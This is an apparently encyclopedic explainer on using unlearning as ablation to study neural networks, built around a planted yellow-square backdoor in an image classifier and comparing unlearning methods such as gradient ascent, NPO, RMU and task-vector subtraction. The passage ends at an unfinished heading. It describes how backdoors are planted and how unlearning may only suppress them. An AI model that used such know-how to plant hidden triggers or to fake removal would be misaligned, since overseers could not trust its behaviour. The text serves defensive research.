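# Unlearning-based ablation: removing concepts and backdoors to study neural networks

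## What it means to ablate by unlearning

Unlearning-based ablation is a way of studying a neural network by making it lose one thing it has learned and then examining what changed. That thing may be a fact, a category of image, or a hidden behaviour that someone planted. The method combines two older practices, ablation and unlearning. Ablation, which comes from brain research, means disabling or removing part of a system to learn what that part did. Unlearning means further training or editing meant to make a model lose chosen knowledge or behaviour while keeping the rest. Developers mostly want unlearning for privacy, copyright or safety, but Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposed using it as a scientific experiment.

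A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers of many small units called neurons. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights, and combines the results into a single number, its activation, which it passes on. Training usually starts from random weights. A formula called the loss measures how far the network's output is from the desired one, and the training procedure makes small changes to the weights to lower it. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations differ with every input. Whatever the network has learned about airplanes is somewhere among the weights, but finding it takes an experiment, because nobody wrote a rule for recognising airplanes into a particular place.

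### Lesions in brains and in networks

In the early nineteenth century the French physician Pierre Flourens removed parts of animals' brains to see which abilities they lost. The animals lost balance and coordination when he removed the cerebellum, and movement and judgement when he removed the cerebrum. Some decades later Paul Broca started with a lost ability and looked for the damage. His patient, nicknamed Tan, understood speech and could communicate by gesture, but the only word he spoke spontaneously was "tan". At autopsy Broca found damage in the left frontal lobe. *How Do We Connect Brain Areas with Cognitive Functions?* (Verma and Kumar, 2022) describes both cases and calls the basic inference a single dissociation: if damage to an area abolishes a function, the function needed that area. In a double dissociation, a second subject with damage elsewhere loses a different function,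 which makes it more likely that the two functions occupy separate places.

Flourens's contemporary Franz Joseph Gall distrusted the method, although he believed firmly that different brain regions do different work. According to *Franz Joseph Gall on the Cerebellum*, he asked how anyone could be sure that the effects of a cut stayed inside the part removed, and he denied that losing a function ever proves that the missing part alone was responsible for it. Neuroscientists later found that brains reorganise after damage and that different neural systems can produce the same behaviour, which *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* (Genon, Reid and colleagues, 2018) calls degeneracy. A patient may keep an ability because another system supplies it, and the researcher then can't learn from the lesion what the lost tissue used to do.

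Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence, brought the word "ablation" into the field in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. Engineers had built every component of speech recognition systems but still could not tell how much each one contributed. Most "ablation studies" in machine-learning papers still try to measure such contributions. The researchers remove a module they have just designed and show that performance drops. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) contrasts this practice with ablation in the neuroscientist's sense, which investigates how a trained network works internally.

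Psychologists ablated networks in the neuroscientist's sense early on, damaging them to model brain injury. People with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain injury, may read "river" as "ocean", and they also confuse words that look alike. Hinton and Shallice (1991) damaged a small network that mapped the spelling of words to their meaning, and it produced the same mixture of errors. Plaut and Shallice (1993) extended this result in *Deep Dyslexia*. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) credits the 1993 work with showing that graded damage can produce crossed deficits in a network without separate modules. If so, even a double dissociation does not prove that two functions depend on separate modules.

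Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, applied the idea to a classifier of handwritten digits with 30 hidden neurons and an accuracy of 94.6%. They switched off single neurons by setting the incoming weights to zero. Removing one neuron lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points and ruined recognition of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. Removing another lowered it by 11.6 points and affected the digit 1 far more than any other, while removing a third lowered it by only 1.4 points. Switching off two neurons at once did more harm than the sum of the two separate losses, which suggests that each could partly compensate for the loss of the other. Large networks can compensate even more. Roll and colleagues produced language deficits in models of about one billion weights by damaging one component of one layer, but in a model of seven billion, the loss of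 a single layer had no detectable effect on their tests. Because other parts of a network can compensate, a null result like this is weak evidence that the removed part was unused.

Positive results also need careful interpretation, because forcing a neuron's output to zero may give later layers a combination of values that never occurred in training, and this may cause some of the failure. Roll and colleagues therefore treat a lesion as a stress test and do not infer a component's normal function directly from the damage. Researchers have tried gentler substitutes, such as replacing an activation with its average over many inputs. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) compares silencing a unit with scrambling it (overwriting its weights with random values).

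### Removing a behaviour instead of a part

In every network experiment described so far, the experimenter picks a neuron or a layer, disables it, and sees which behaviour fails. With unlearning, the experimenter instead picks a behaviour, trains the network until the behaviour stops, and sees which parts changed.

Broca's work is the closer precedent for unlearning, since he too began with a lost ability and searched the brain tissue for the cause. But an injury caused his patient Tan's loss of speech, whereas in unlearning the experimenter first chooses which ability to remove, and training then changes the weights in whatever way removes it. The changed weights may not be the ones that originally produced the behaviour.

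The reversal is still attractive. Single neurons often help to encode several concepts at once, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) stresses in discussing the limits of ablation, so disabling one neuron disturbs several concepts and may remove none of them. Unlearning doesn't require guessing in advance where the target is stored, and most methods penalise damage to everything else.

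Unlike disabling parts of a network directly, unlearning repairs the network while damaging it. Meyes and colleagues disabled up to 80% of the filters (groups of weights that detect a visual pattern) in one layer of a large image classifier, and a single episode of further training recovered most of the lost accuracy. Unlearning is itself further training, so some of the weights it changes will be part of the repair.

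### A classifier with a yellow square

Suppose an image classifier sorts photographs into ten categories, including airplane, dog and truck. Before training, someone pastes a small yellow square into a few hundred pictures without airplanes and labels them all "airplane". The trained network classifies ordinary photographs normally, but it classifies any picture with the square as "airplane".

This is a backdoor: a hidden behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger is the pattern or phrase that sets the backdoor off, here the yellow square. The usual measure of a backdoor's strength is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor behaviour appears:

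$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{triggered test pictures that the network labels "airplane"}}{\text{all triggered test pictures}}$$

Experimenters normally leave real airplanes out of the count, because the network should label those "airplane" with or without the square.

"Concept" is the broader term, covering anything a network has learned that an experimenter can tie to a recognisable behaviour, such as the category "dog", the fact that Paris is the capital of France, or the rule about the yellow square. To remove a concept, the experimenter divides the data into a forget set and a retain set. The forget set contains the data whose effect should be removed, which for the yellow square rule is the pictures with the square and the false label. The retain set contains the data whose effect should stay, here the ordinary photographs, including those of real airplanes.

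The boundary between the two sets is sharp for the yellow square, but it rarely is for knowledge. Yang wants to make a language model forget a theorem and then test whether it can prove the theorem again from permitted axioms, using a proof checker to verify the result. Deleting only the theorem's statement would achieve little, so his forget set, which he calls the forget-closure, also includes paraphrases, the intermediate lemmas, and chains of reasoning that lead back to the theorem. The proposal includes no experiments, and compiling a complete forget-closure would be a large task.

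After unlearning, researchers look at which weights and activations changed to learn where the network stores the behaviour. To learn what else depends on that behaviour, they test everything they did not try to remove. If the classifier stops responding to the square and also gets worse at yellow trucks, the two may rely on some of the same parts of the network, or the unlearning may have been imprecise. Researchers need a standard of comparison to tell these explanations apart.

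### Three models to compare

An unlearning experiment ideally involves three networks.

| Model | How the experimenter obtains it | Ordinary photographs | Photographs with the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | Trains on the forget set and the retain set | Correct labels | "Airplane" |
| Unlearned model | Applies an unlearning method to the full model | Correct labels, if nothing else broke | Correct labels, if the method worked |
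| Reference model | Trains a new network without the forget set | Correct labels | Correct labels |

Comparing the full model with the unlearned one shows what the unlearning method did. The reference model shows what complete removal would look like. If the unlearned model has become worse at recognising yellow trucks but the reference model recognises them well, the network didn't need the backdoor to recognise them, and the harm came from how this particular full model was organised or from the unlearning method.

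Comparing the unlearned model with the reference also helps detect unlearning that has gone too far. The reference will misclassify a few ships as airplanes, with or without a square, so its ASR will be slightly above zero. An unlearned model with an ASR of exactly zero may have learned a new rule, "never airplane when the square is present". It would then still be responding to the trigger, and would mislabel a real airplane with a square on it.

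In *Decoupled Distillation to Erase* (2025), the target is a whole category. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, the original network recognised the chosen category 97% of the time and the other nine about 95% of the time. A network retrained without the category scored 0% on it and still about 95% on the rest, so an unlearned model should do the same. Retraining a language model takes far more computation, and some benchmarks supply both the original and the retrained model. *RA$^2$* (2026) uses one of these, MUSE-Books, whose original model has memorised passages from books.

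The reference model is a better guide to behaviour than to where functions are located in the network. In *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018) trained the same robot-control network five times from different random starts, and the internal layouts differed greatly. They switched off groups of neurons and sorted the groups by the effect on the robot's movements. They found six recurring types, each present in at least four of the five networks but in no fixed position. So neuron 12 of a reference model need not correspond to neuron 12 of the full model. Starting both models from the same random weights helps, but does not ensure that they stay aligned through training.

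### Why researchers plant backdoors

Nobody can list every picture that shaped a natural concept such as "dog", and a network trained without dogs would also handle cats and wolves differently. A planted backdoor avoids most of these problems. The experimenter knows the trigger, the false label and every doctored picture, so the forget set is exact and the ASR has a clear meaning. To train a twin without the backdoor, the experimenter only has to leave those pictures out. Because the rule about the square has no use in ordinary photographs, a good removal should barely affect accuracy on them, and any drop suggests a flawed removal.

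The same reasoning applies to facts. *MAAT* (2026) first trains a language model on a set of facts, confirms that the model can reproduce both the facts it should forget and those it should keep, and only then applies unlearning. Without this check, the model might fail to state a fact after unlearning because it never learned it.

An experimenter who plants a backdoor knows what they put into the network but not which neurons encode it, so claims about its location need separate evidence. A yellow square is also unusually self-contained, and a method that isolates it cleanly may do much worse on knowledge that became entangled with everything else during training.

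### Whether a concept is used, and how

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, worked out formally what an ablation can establish. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model, with a few variables a person can understand, correctly summarises a detailed one such as a neural network. Their summary of an ablation has three variables: the input X, the output Y, and a switch Z that takes the value 1 when the experimenter has erased the concept C and 0 otherwise. Write N(x) for the intact network's output on input x, and A_C(x) for the output one expects from a network that lacks the concept. Then

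$$Y = \begin{cases} A_C(x) & \text{if } Z = 1 \text{ and } A_C \text{ covers the input } x \\ N(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The erasure succeeds if the altered network behaves as the formula requires, which means that it fails where the concept matters and stays the same everywhere else. For the classifier, A_C covers the pictures with a yellow square and returns the label each would have received without it. (The "failure" is an improvement in this case.)

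The formula has a switch for the concept's presence but no variable for the concept itself. It doesn't represent whether the network has detected a square, where the square is in the picture, or what later layers do with that information. Geiger and colleagues conclude that although ablation studies try to determine whether a model uses a concept, "they do not characterize how that concept is used." For example, one network might raise the score for "airplane" whenever the square appears, while another might lower the scores of the other nine categories. Erasing the backdoor would give the same result in both.

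To tell them apart, researchers use activation patching, in which they replace an internal state in one run of a model with the state from another run or another model, to see what information the state carries. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) similarly distinguishes ablation, which measures how much a component matters, from patching, which traces how components affect one another. An ordinary ablation targets a component that the experimenter chose, so a success at least implicates that component. Unlearning may change every weight in the network, so a success is weaker evidence about which component matters.

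Unlearning may also suppress a concept without removing it, so that the behaviour stops showing but its basis stays in the weights. An ASR near zero is compatible with either suppression or removal, which is why Yang makes removal a condition of his experiment. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, found traces of supposedly erased concepts even in very small networks. Suppose an early layer of the classifier detects the yellow square and a late layer turns that signal into the answer "airplane". Unlearning might dismantle the detector, or it might only cut the connection to the answer. If it only cut the connection, the changed weights would be in the late layer, and an experimenter who took them for the backdoor's location would be wrong. The experimenter would also misjudge what depends on the detector, because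 anything else that relied on it would keep working and would look as if it had never needed it.

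## Ways of removing a concept or a backdoor

Researchers can remove a concept by changing a network's weights or by changing its activations while it processes an input. A change to the weights affects every later input, whereas a change to the activations lasts only for that run.

In this section, $\theta$ is all the weights of a network, $\theta_{\text{full}}$ is their values in the full model, and $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the network gives to answer $y$ on input $x$. The forget set is $F$, the retain set is $R$, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. The usual loss on one example is $-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$, which is small when the desired answer $y$ has a high probability.

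### Raising the loss on the forget set

Gradient ascent is ordinary training in reverse, since it changes the weights to raise the loss on the forget set:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{F}\left[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size. The method needs only the forget set and may change any weight that affects the loss there. In the yellow-square example, each step makes the false label "airplane" less probable on the doctored pictures. Raising the loss on triggered data in this way is called poison unlearning, whereas clean unlearning raises it on ordinary data to expose the backdoor's neurons.

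*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) explains the reasoning behind gradient ascent. The original training lowered the loss on the forget set, so raising that loss should roughly undo the set's contribution.

A network with a single weight $w$ shows why the undoing is only rough. Let the probability of the answer $y=1$ be

$$p = \text{sigmoid}(wx) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-wx}}$$

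When $w=2$, the forget example $x=1$, $y=1$ has $p \approx 0.88$. The derivative of the loss with respect to $w$ is $-(1-p)x$, or about $-0.12$. One ascent step at rate 5 gives $w = 2 - 5 \times 0.119 \approx 1.40$, and $p$ falls to about 0.80. For a retained example with $x=2$ and $y=1$, $p$ also falls, from 0.98 to 0.94, because both examples depend on the same weight. In a large network, examples share many weights but rely on them in different proportions, so there is some room to change one answer while keeping another.

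The factor $1-p$ grows as the forgotten answer becomes less probable, so the first four steps lower $w$ by 0.60, 0.99, 1.98 and 4.14. This brings $w$ to $-5.70$, where the network gives the retained answer a probability close to zero. Gradient ascent has no stopping point, because the loss has no upper limit.

In language models, gradient ascent leads to what Zhang and colleagues call catastrophic collapse, in which general ability drops quickly and the output turns to gibberish. They used a benchmark with 200 invented authors, each the subject of 20 questions and answers. When they tried to make a model forget 1% of these authors, gradient ascent did best at the sixth step and then got much worse. The experimenter has to choose when to stop, and stopping later adds general damage that has little to do with the invented authors.

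The obvious remedy is to train on the retain set at the same time. *TOFU* (2024), the work that introduced the benchmark of invented authors, describes this as gradient difference. Training lowers the combined loss

$$L_{\text{GD}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{R}\left[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

The first term falls as the forgotten answers become less probable, and the second falls as the retained answers become more probable. A variant replaces the second term with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new and original models' predictions on the retain set. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

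In the one-weight network, gradient difference stops the collapse but cannot separate the two examples, because its two terms push the same weight in opposite directions. Repeated steps settle at $w \approx 0.88$, where the answer to be forgotten has a probability of 0.71 and the one to be retained 0.85. In a larger network, the retain term also drives the repair that makes any map of the changed weights less precise.

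Negative preference optimization (NPO) slows the ascent instead. It comes from preference training, in which developers show a model a better and a worse answer to the same question. NPO keeps only the worse one, the answer to forget, and compares its current probability with its probability in the full model:

$$L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{full}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

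The setting $\beta$ controls how strongly the comparison counts, and as it approaches zero the method turns into gradient ascent. The gradient of this loss is the gradient-ascent one with an extra weight on each example:

$$W = \frac{2\,p_\theta^{\,\beta}}{p_\theta^{\,\beta}+p_{\text{full}}^{\,\beta}}$$

At the start the two probabilities are equal and $W$ is 1. Once the answer has become much less probable than it was, $W$ is close to zero and the example hardly affects training any more. In the one-weight network with $\beta=1$ and the same learning rate, the first step is identical to gradient ascent, but the fifth lowers $w$ by only 0.59, compared with 4.98 for gradient ascent. The retained answer is lost in both cases, because NPO by itself does nothing to protect it. Zhang and colleagues proved that in a simple model of this type, the distance from the original weights grows linearly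 with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO.

They also tested NPO with a retain term on a harder task, forgetting 10% of the authors. They measured forgetting by the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with a reference model, and counted a value above 0.05 as meaningful. Only NPO with the retain term exceeded 0.05 while preserving most of the model's general ability. This ranking may not carry over to other models and settings. In a comparison in *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026), NPO scored 0.00 on the same 10% task with each of three newer Llama models.

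The fading weight helps an analysis by limiting collateral damage, but it also nearly stops training once the answer has become improbable, whether or not the network still encodes it.

### Redirecting internal states

Gradient ascent and NPO define success by the network's output. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) defines it by an internal state, the list of activations at one layer. Write $h_\theta(x)$ for that state at a chosen layer $\ell$. As Huu-Tien, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, write it, the loss is

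$$L_{\text{RMU}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{F}\,\lVert h_\theta(x) - c\,u\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\,\lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\text{full}}(x)\rVert^2$$

The vector $u$ is a random direction that stays fixed during training, and $c$ sets how far along $u$ the states should move. The first term pushes the states for all forget-set texts toward the same meaningless point. The second term keeps the states for retained texts where they were, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of this term. Later layers then receive little usable information about a forget-set text, and the model answers wrongly or incoherently.

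Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) developed RMU in *The WMDP Benchmark* to remove knowledge useful for building weapons. One version, called CUT, used a meaningful direction instead of a random one. To find this direction, they ran the model on the prompts "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at" a given topic, and subtracted the second state from the first. They found that it was enough to compute the loss at layer $\ell$ and update only that layer and the two before it.

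When only a few layers are updated, the location of the changed weights reflects the experimenter's settings, not where the model stored the knowledge. If the experimenter chooses layer 7, all the changed weights will be in layers 5, 6 and 7, wherever the knowledge was originally stored. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) tunes the target layer and the updated layers separately, to control how widely the changes spread. The new weights are also no easier to interpret than the old ones, as *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) points out.

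If RMU fails at a layer, that is also weak evidence about the layer's role. Huu-Tien, Pham and colleagues found that RMU is less effective in middle and late layers, and traced this to the forgetting term, which does not converge when the original internal states are longer than $c$. Their variant, Adaptive RMU, scales the target to the length of each original state and works at most layers. Someone using the original version could easily conclude that late layers had nothing to do with the knowledge.

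The choice of retain set also has a large influence on the result. CUT lowered the accuracy of the model Zephyr-7B on hazardous biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But the model also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology. The simpler explanation is that Li and colleagues used general encyclopedia text as the retain set, so nothing protected that knowledge. Another possibility is that introductory virology depends on the hazardous knowledge.

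Unlearning can even add a behaviour that resembles a backdoor. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Huu-Tien, Thanh-Tung and colleagues (2025) replaced one wrong option in ordinary MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the forget set, and left the correct answers unchanged. Relative to the original model, accuracy fell by an average of 23% after RMU and two related methods, and by 43% after six methods from the NPO family. They argue that training ties words in the forget set to disrupted internal states, so any one of these words can act as a trigger. A researcher could therefore mistake a reaction that unlearning created for a loss of knowledge.

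Kim and colleagues question the use of one layer for the whole forget set. They found that the layer at which a model has settled on its answer varies widely from input to input. Their method, TULIP, estimates that layer for each input and reduces the squared cosine between the internal state $h$ and the vector $v_t$ that the output layer uses to score the forgotten word $t$:

$$L_{\text{TULIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\left(\frac{h\cdot v_t}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert v_t\rVert}\right)^2\right]$$

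The method first applies the network's final normalization to $h$, and a retain term protects the states of other texts at every layer. When the cosine is zero, the state has no component that directly raises or lowers the word's score. On the 10% task with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, TULIP scored 0.72 and RMU scored 0.04 on the same forgetting measure. However, the loss constrains only one direction, so training could satisfy it by moving the information to another direction.

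Methods that act on internal states do not always remove a target more deeply than methods that act on outputs. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, scored how much of the target had disappeared inside a one-billion-weight model, from 0 for intact to 1 for gone. At each method's best setting, chosen without regard to this score, gradient difference scored 0.52, NPO scored 0.62, and RMU, which acts on internal states, scored 0.67. SimNPO, a version of NPO that drops the comparison with the full model and corrects for answer length, scored 0.74, although it defines success only by output.

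### Subtracting a task vector

To subtract a task vector, the experimenter first makes the model better at the thing it should forget. Further training on the target moves the weights from $\theta_{\text{full}}$ to $\theta_{\text{strong}}$. The difference is the task vector, and the experimenter takes a scaled copy of it away from the original weights:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{strong}} - \theta_{\text{full}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{unlearned}} = \theta_{\text{full}} - \lambda\tau$$

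*Task Vector Bases* (2025) describes the general method, which can start from any pretrained model. The method trains the model further, using only examples of the target, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original weights. The subtraction alters every weight that moved during the extra training.

For a single step with $\lambda=1$, subtraction gives the same result as gradient ascent. In the one-weight network, one training step on the forget example raises $w$ from 2 to 2.60, and subtracting the 0.60 from the original 2 gives 1.40 again. With more steps, the methods give different results because training steps shrink as the answer becomes more probable. Two training steps give a task vector of 0.94 and an unlearned weight of 1.06, while two steps of gradient ascent would lower $w$ to 0.42.

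The effect of subtracting a task vector depends on its direction as well as its length. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) compared task vectors for image classification with random vectors of the same length. As the scale increased, task vectors at first lowered accuracy on the target task faster than on a control task. Random vectors lowered both accuracies together, and no scale produced a model that was poor on the target task and good on the control task. Any unlearning experiment could use random vectors as a control, to separate the effect of a particular change from the effect of disturbing the weights by that amount.

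The choice of $\lambda$ decides how selective the removal is. In experiments that carried such edits from one image model to another, *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) measured these average losses of accuracy:

| Strength $\lambda$ | Target task | CIFAR-100 (control) | ImageNet (control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.0 points | 1.0 points | 1.7 points |
| 1 | 35.2 points | 4.5 points | 6.7 points |

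Beyond $\lambda=1$, performance on the target and the controls fell in parallel, and near complete erasure, the last eight points of forgetting came with a 25-point drop on a control. Someone who insists on complete removal may therefore be analysing a generally degraded network. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) proved that subtraction can succeed when the target is unrelated to the retained tasks or contradicts them. The proof concerns a simplified setting in which a single pattern decides each answer. The cases where it shows that subtraction can succeed exclude tasks that support one another, which are the ones a study of dependence most needs.

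The changes to the weights can also be tiny. Kodama and colleagues measured how far unlearning turned the weights that encoded a concept in their small networks, on a scale where 0 means the same direction and 1 means a right angle. The average distance was at most 0.002 after gradient ascent and 0.017 after task-vector subtraction, although both methods had stopped the networks from recognising the concept.

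### Training toward a substitute

Raising a loss tells the network what not to answer and leaves open what it should do instead. Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), from Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, specifies the alternative. The full model reads each forget-set text three times: once plainly, once after a prompt $c_-$ that presents the writer as an expert on the concept, and once after a prompt $c_+$ that presents the writer as a novice. For each next word $x_t$ after the earlier words $x_{<t}$, the target probability is

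$$p_{\text{target}}(x_t\mid x_{<t}) \propto p_{\text{full}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})\left(\frac{p_{\text{full}}(x_t\mid c_+,x_{<t})}{p_{\text{full}}(x_t\mid c_-,x_{<t})}\right)^{\eta}$$

In this formula, $\eta$ is the strength of the erasure, not a learning rate. Suppose only two next words are possible, a technical term and an everyday one, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 without either prompt. These become 0.8 and 0.2 after the expert prompt, and 0.2 and 0.8 after the novice prompt. With $\eta=1$, the formula multiplies 0.6 by 0.25 and 0.4 by 4, then rescales the results to give targets of about 0.09 and 0.91. Training moves the model toward these targets on the forget set and toward its own original predictions on the retain set. For smaller models, a further term keeps the text fluent.

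ELM keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additions, called low-rank adapters, in the early layers. Gandikota and colleagues found this placement the most effective, but the experimenter chooses where to make the changes, as with RMU. On Zephyr-7B the two methods gave similar accuracy: 29.7% for ELM and 30.5% for RMU on hazardous biology, and 56.6% and 57.5% on MMLU. Both produced abnormal activations in the early layers when the model processed forget-set text. The size of the activations returned to normal in the middle layers after ELM, but stayed abnormal through the remaining layers after RMU. Failures after RMU may therefore occur because later layers receive activations unlike those in training.

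Gandikota and colleagues also removed parts of the loss one at a time. Without the retain term, accuracy on MMLU fell to 23.6%, below chance. With random targets in place of the calculated ones, accuracy on hazardous biology stayed at 57.9%, so the calculated targets were responsible for most of the forgetting. Even the complete method reduced performance on closely related concepts. Meeting the targets also doesn't show that a network has forgotten everything about the topic, because it could recognise the topic and then answer as a novice would.

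Some researchers use a much simpler substitute, training the model to reply "I don't know" to questions about the target. In the comparison by Lee and colleagues, the plain version of this method scored only 0.25 for internal removal, the lowest of eight.

For a backdoor with a known trigger, the right substitute is obvious: the true label. Write $x\oplus t$ for a picture $x$ after the experimenter has pasted the trigger $t$ into it. Training the network to ignore the trigger means lowering

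$$L_{\text{ignore}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{R}\left[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x\oplus t)\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

where $y$ is the correct label in both terms. The experimenter needs the trigger and a supply of correctly labelled pictures, and training may change any weight. If the pictures include real airplanes, the network can't succeed with the crude rule "never airplane when the square is present", as it could under poison unlearning. It may still keep the detector for the square and learn a second rule that cancels the detector's effect. The new rule may also cover only the size, colour and position of the squares used in training.

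### Intervening during one run

In an activation ablation, the experimenter runs the intact network, overwrites some activations partway through, and lets the remaining layers finish the calculation. If $h_j(x)$ is the activation of unit $j$ on input $x$, the three usual replacements are

$$h_j(x)\leftarrow 0, \qquad h_j(x)\leftarrow \mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[h_j(x')\right], \qquad h_j(x)\leftarrow h_j(x')$$

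Zero ablation needs no data beyond the test input, mean ablation needs a sample of inputs to average over, and resample ablation takes the value from another input $x'$ drawn at random.

Zero, mean and resample ablation can each mislead. If a neuron's activation is 6 when a picture contains the yellow square and 2 when it does not, zero ablation sets it to a value it never takes. If half of the sample pictures contain the square, mean ablation sets it to 4, which it never takes either. Resample ablation sets it to 2 or 6, both ordinary values, but the neuron may then indicate a square while its neighbours indicate none. The result also varies with the draw, so the experimenter has to repeat it many times. What mean and resample ablation remove depends on the sample. If no picture in it contains the square, both set the neuron to 2, which better imitates the square's absence.

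Geiger and colleagues distinguish hard interventions, which fix a variable at a given value, from soft interventions, which replace the function that computes the variable. Zero and mean ablation are hard interventions. Unlearning is a soft intervention on potentially every neuron at once, because it changes the weights used to compute activations but still lets the activations vary with the input. A hard intervention leaves the functions that later layers compute unchanged, whereas unlearning may alter them to accommodate the removal.

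Because unlearning makes a lasting change to the model, researchers can run any test on the unlearned model that they can run on the full model, and they can train it further to see whether the behaviour comes back. An ablation requires an overwrite on every run, although researchers can make a zero ablation permanent by setting the right weights to zero.

### Projecting out a concept direction

Since a concept rarely has a neuron to itself, experimenters also remove directions that run across many neurons. If a simple weighted sum of the activations reveals whether the concept is present, the weights of that sum define a direction $v$, and the experimenter can remove the part of the state that lies along it:

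$$h \leftarrow h - \frac{v\cdot h}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v$$

Removing the direction $(1, 0)$ from the state $(3, 4)$ gives $(0, 4)$. Everything at right angles to the direction is unchanged. This is neither a hard nor a soft intervention, because the new state depends on the old one. Geiger and colleagues extended their theory to such operations, which modify a calculation without replacing it, to cover concepts spread over overlapping groups of neurons.

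One projection is rarely enough, because a linear classifier (one that uses only a weighted sum) may still detect the concept using different weights. In iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the experimenter trains a linear classifier to detect the concept, projects out its direction, and repeats this with a new classifier on what remains until no linear classifier does better than guessing. Amnesic probing applies INLP to test whether a model uses a property. However, each round removes another direction, so after many rounds the states have lost a good deal of information besides the concept.

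Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) calculates the removal in one step. It uses labelled states to find how each activation varies with the concept label $z$, and applies

$$h \leftarrow h - M^{+}PM\,(h-\mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average state. The matrix $M$ rescales the states so that they vary equally in all directions, $P$ projects onto the directions that correlate with $z$ after the rescaling, and $M^{+}$ reverses the rescaling. In the simplest case, with a yes-or-no concept and states that already vary equally in every direction, LEACE finds the line between the average state with the concept and the average state without it, and moves every state to the same position along that line. On the data used to calculate it, no linear classifier can then beat a constant guess, and the states have moved as little as possible on average.

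The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Later layers of a network are not linear and may still recover the concept from combinations of activations. The projection also removes some information about correlated concepts. If most yellow objects in the sample are squares, it removes some information about yellow, so worse recognition of yellow trucks would be weak evidence that the network used the backdoor to recognise them.

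Another method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express the model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. An experimenter can suppress a concept without retraining the model by clamping the features tied to it (holding them at a chosen value). *Don't Forget It!* proposes clamping under set conditions as a more interpretable alternative to RMU. The results depend on whether the dictionary has separate features for the concept.

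### The methods compared

| Method | Data it needs | Lasting? | Main confound in an analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Forget set | Yes | General damage that grows with every step |
| Gradient difference | Forget and retain sets | Yes | Repair of retained abilities mixes with removal |
| NPO | Forget set and the full model's predictions, usually a retain set | Yes | Training fades once the output changes, even if the knowledge remains |
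| RMU | Forget and retain sets | Yes | The experimenter chooses the layers, and forget-set words come to act like triggers |
| Task-vector subtraction | Examples of the target | Yes | Selectivity depends on the strength of the subtraction |
| ELM | Forget and retain sets, expert and novice prompts | Yes | The experimenter chooses the layers, and the model may learn to act as a novice |
| Training to ignore a trigger | The trigger and correctly labelled inputs | Yes | A new rule may cancel the backdoor and leave its detector intact |
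| Zero ablation | None beyond the test input | No | The value zero may never occur in normal use |
| Mean ablation | A sample of inputs | No | The average may be unnatural and depends on the sample |
| Resample ablation | A sample of inputs | No | Mismatched activations, and results that vary with the draw |
| INLP | Internal states with concept labels | No, unless built into the weights | Repeated projections remove other information |
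| LEACE | Internal states with concept labels | No, unless built into the weights | Nonlinear traces survive, and correlated concepts suffer |

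## Exposing backdoor neurons by unlearning clean data

Poison unlearning needs pictures that contain the trigger. An analyst who downloads a classifier and suspects a backdoor has no such pictures, because the attacker kept the trigger secret. The analyst usually does have the network and a small set of ordinary, correctly labelled pictures. Several groups therefore tried clean unlearning, in which they made the network unlearn its ordinary task and looked for neurons that stood out.

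The approach treats backdoor training as learning two tasks at once, the ordinary one and the rule about the yellow square. The tasks are largely unrelated, so the network may use partly different neurons for each. If so, unlearning the ordinary task should affect the two groups of neurons differently.

### Reconstructive Neuron Pruning

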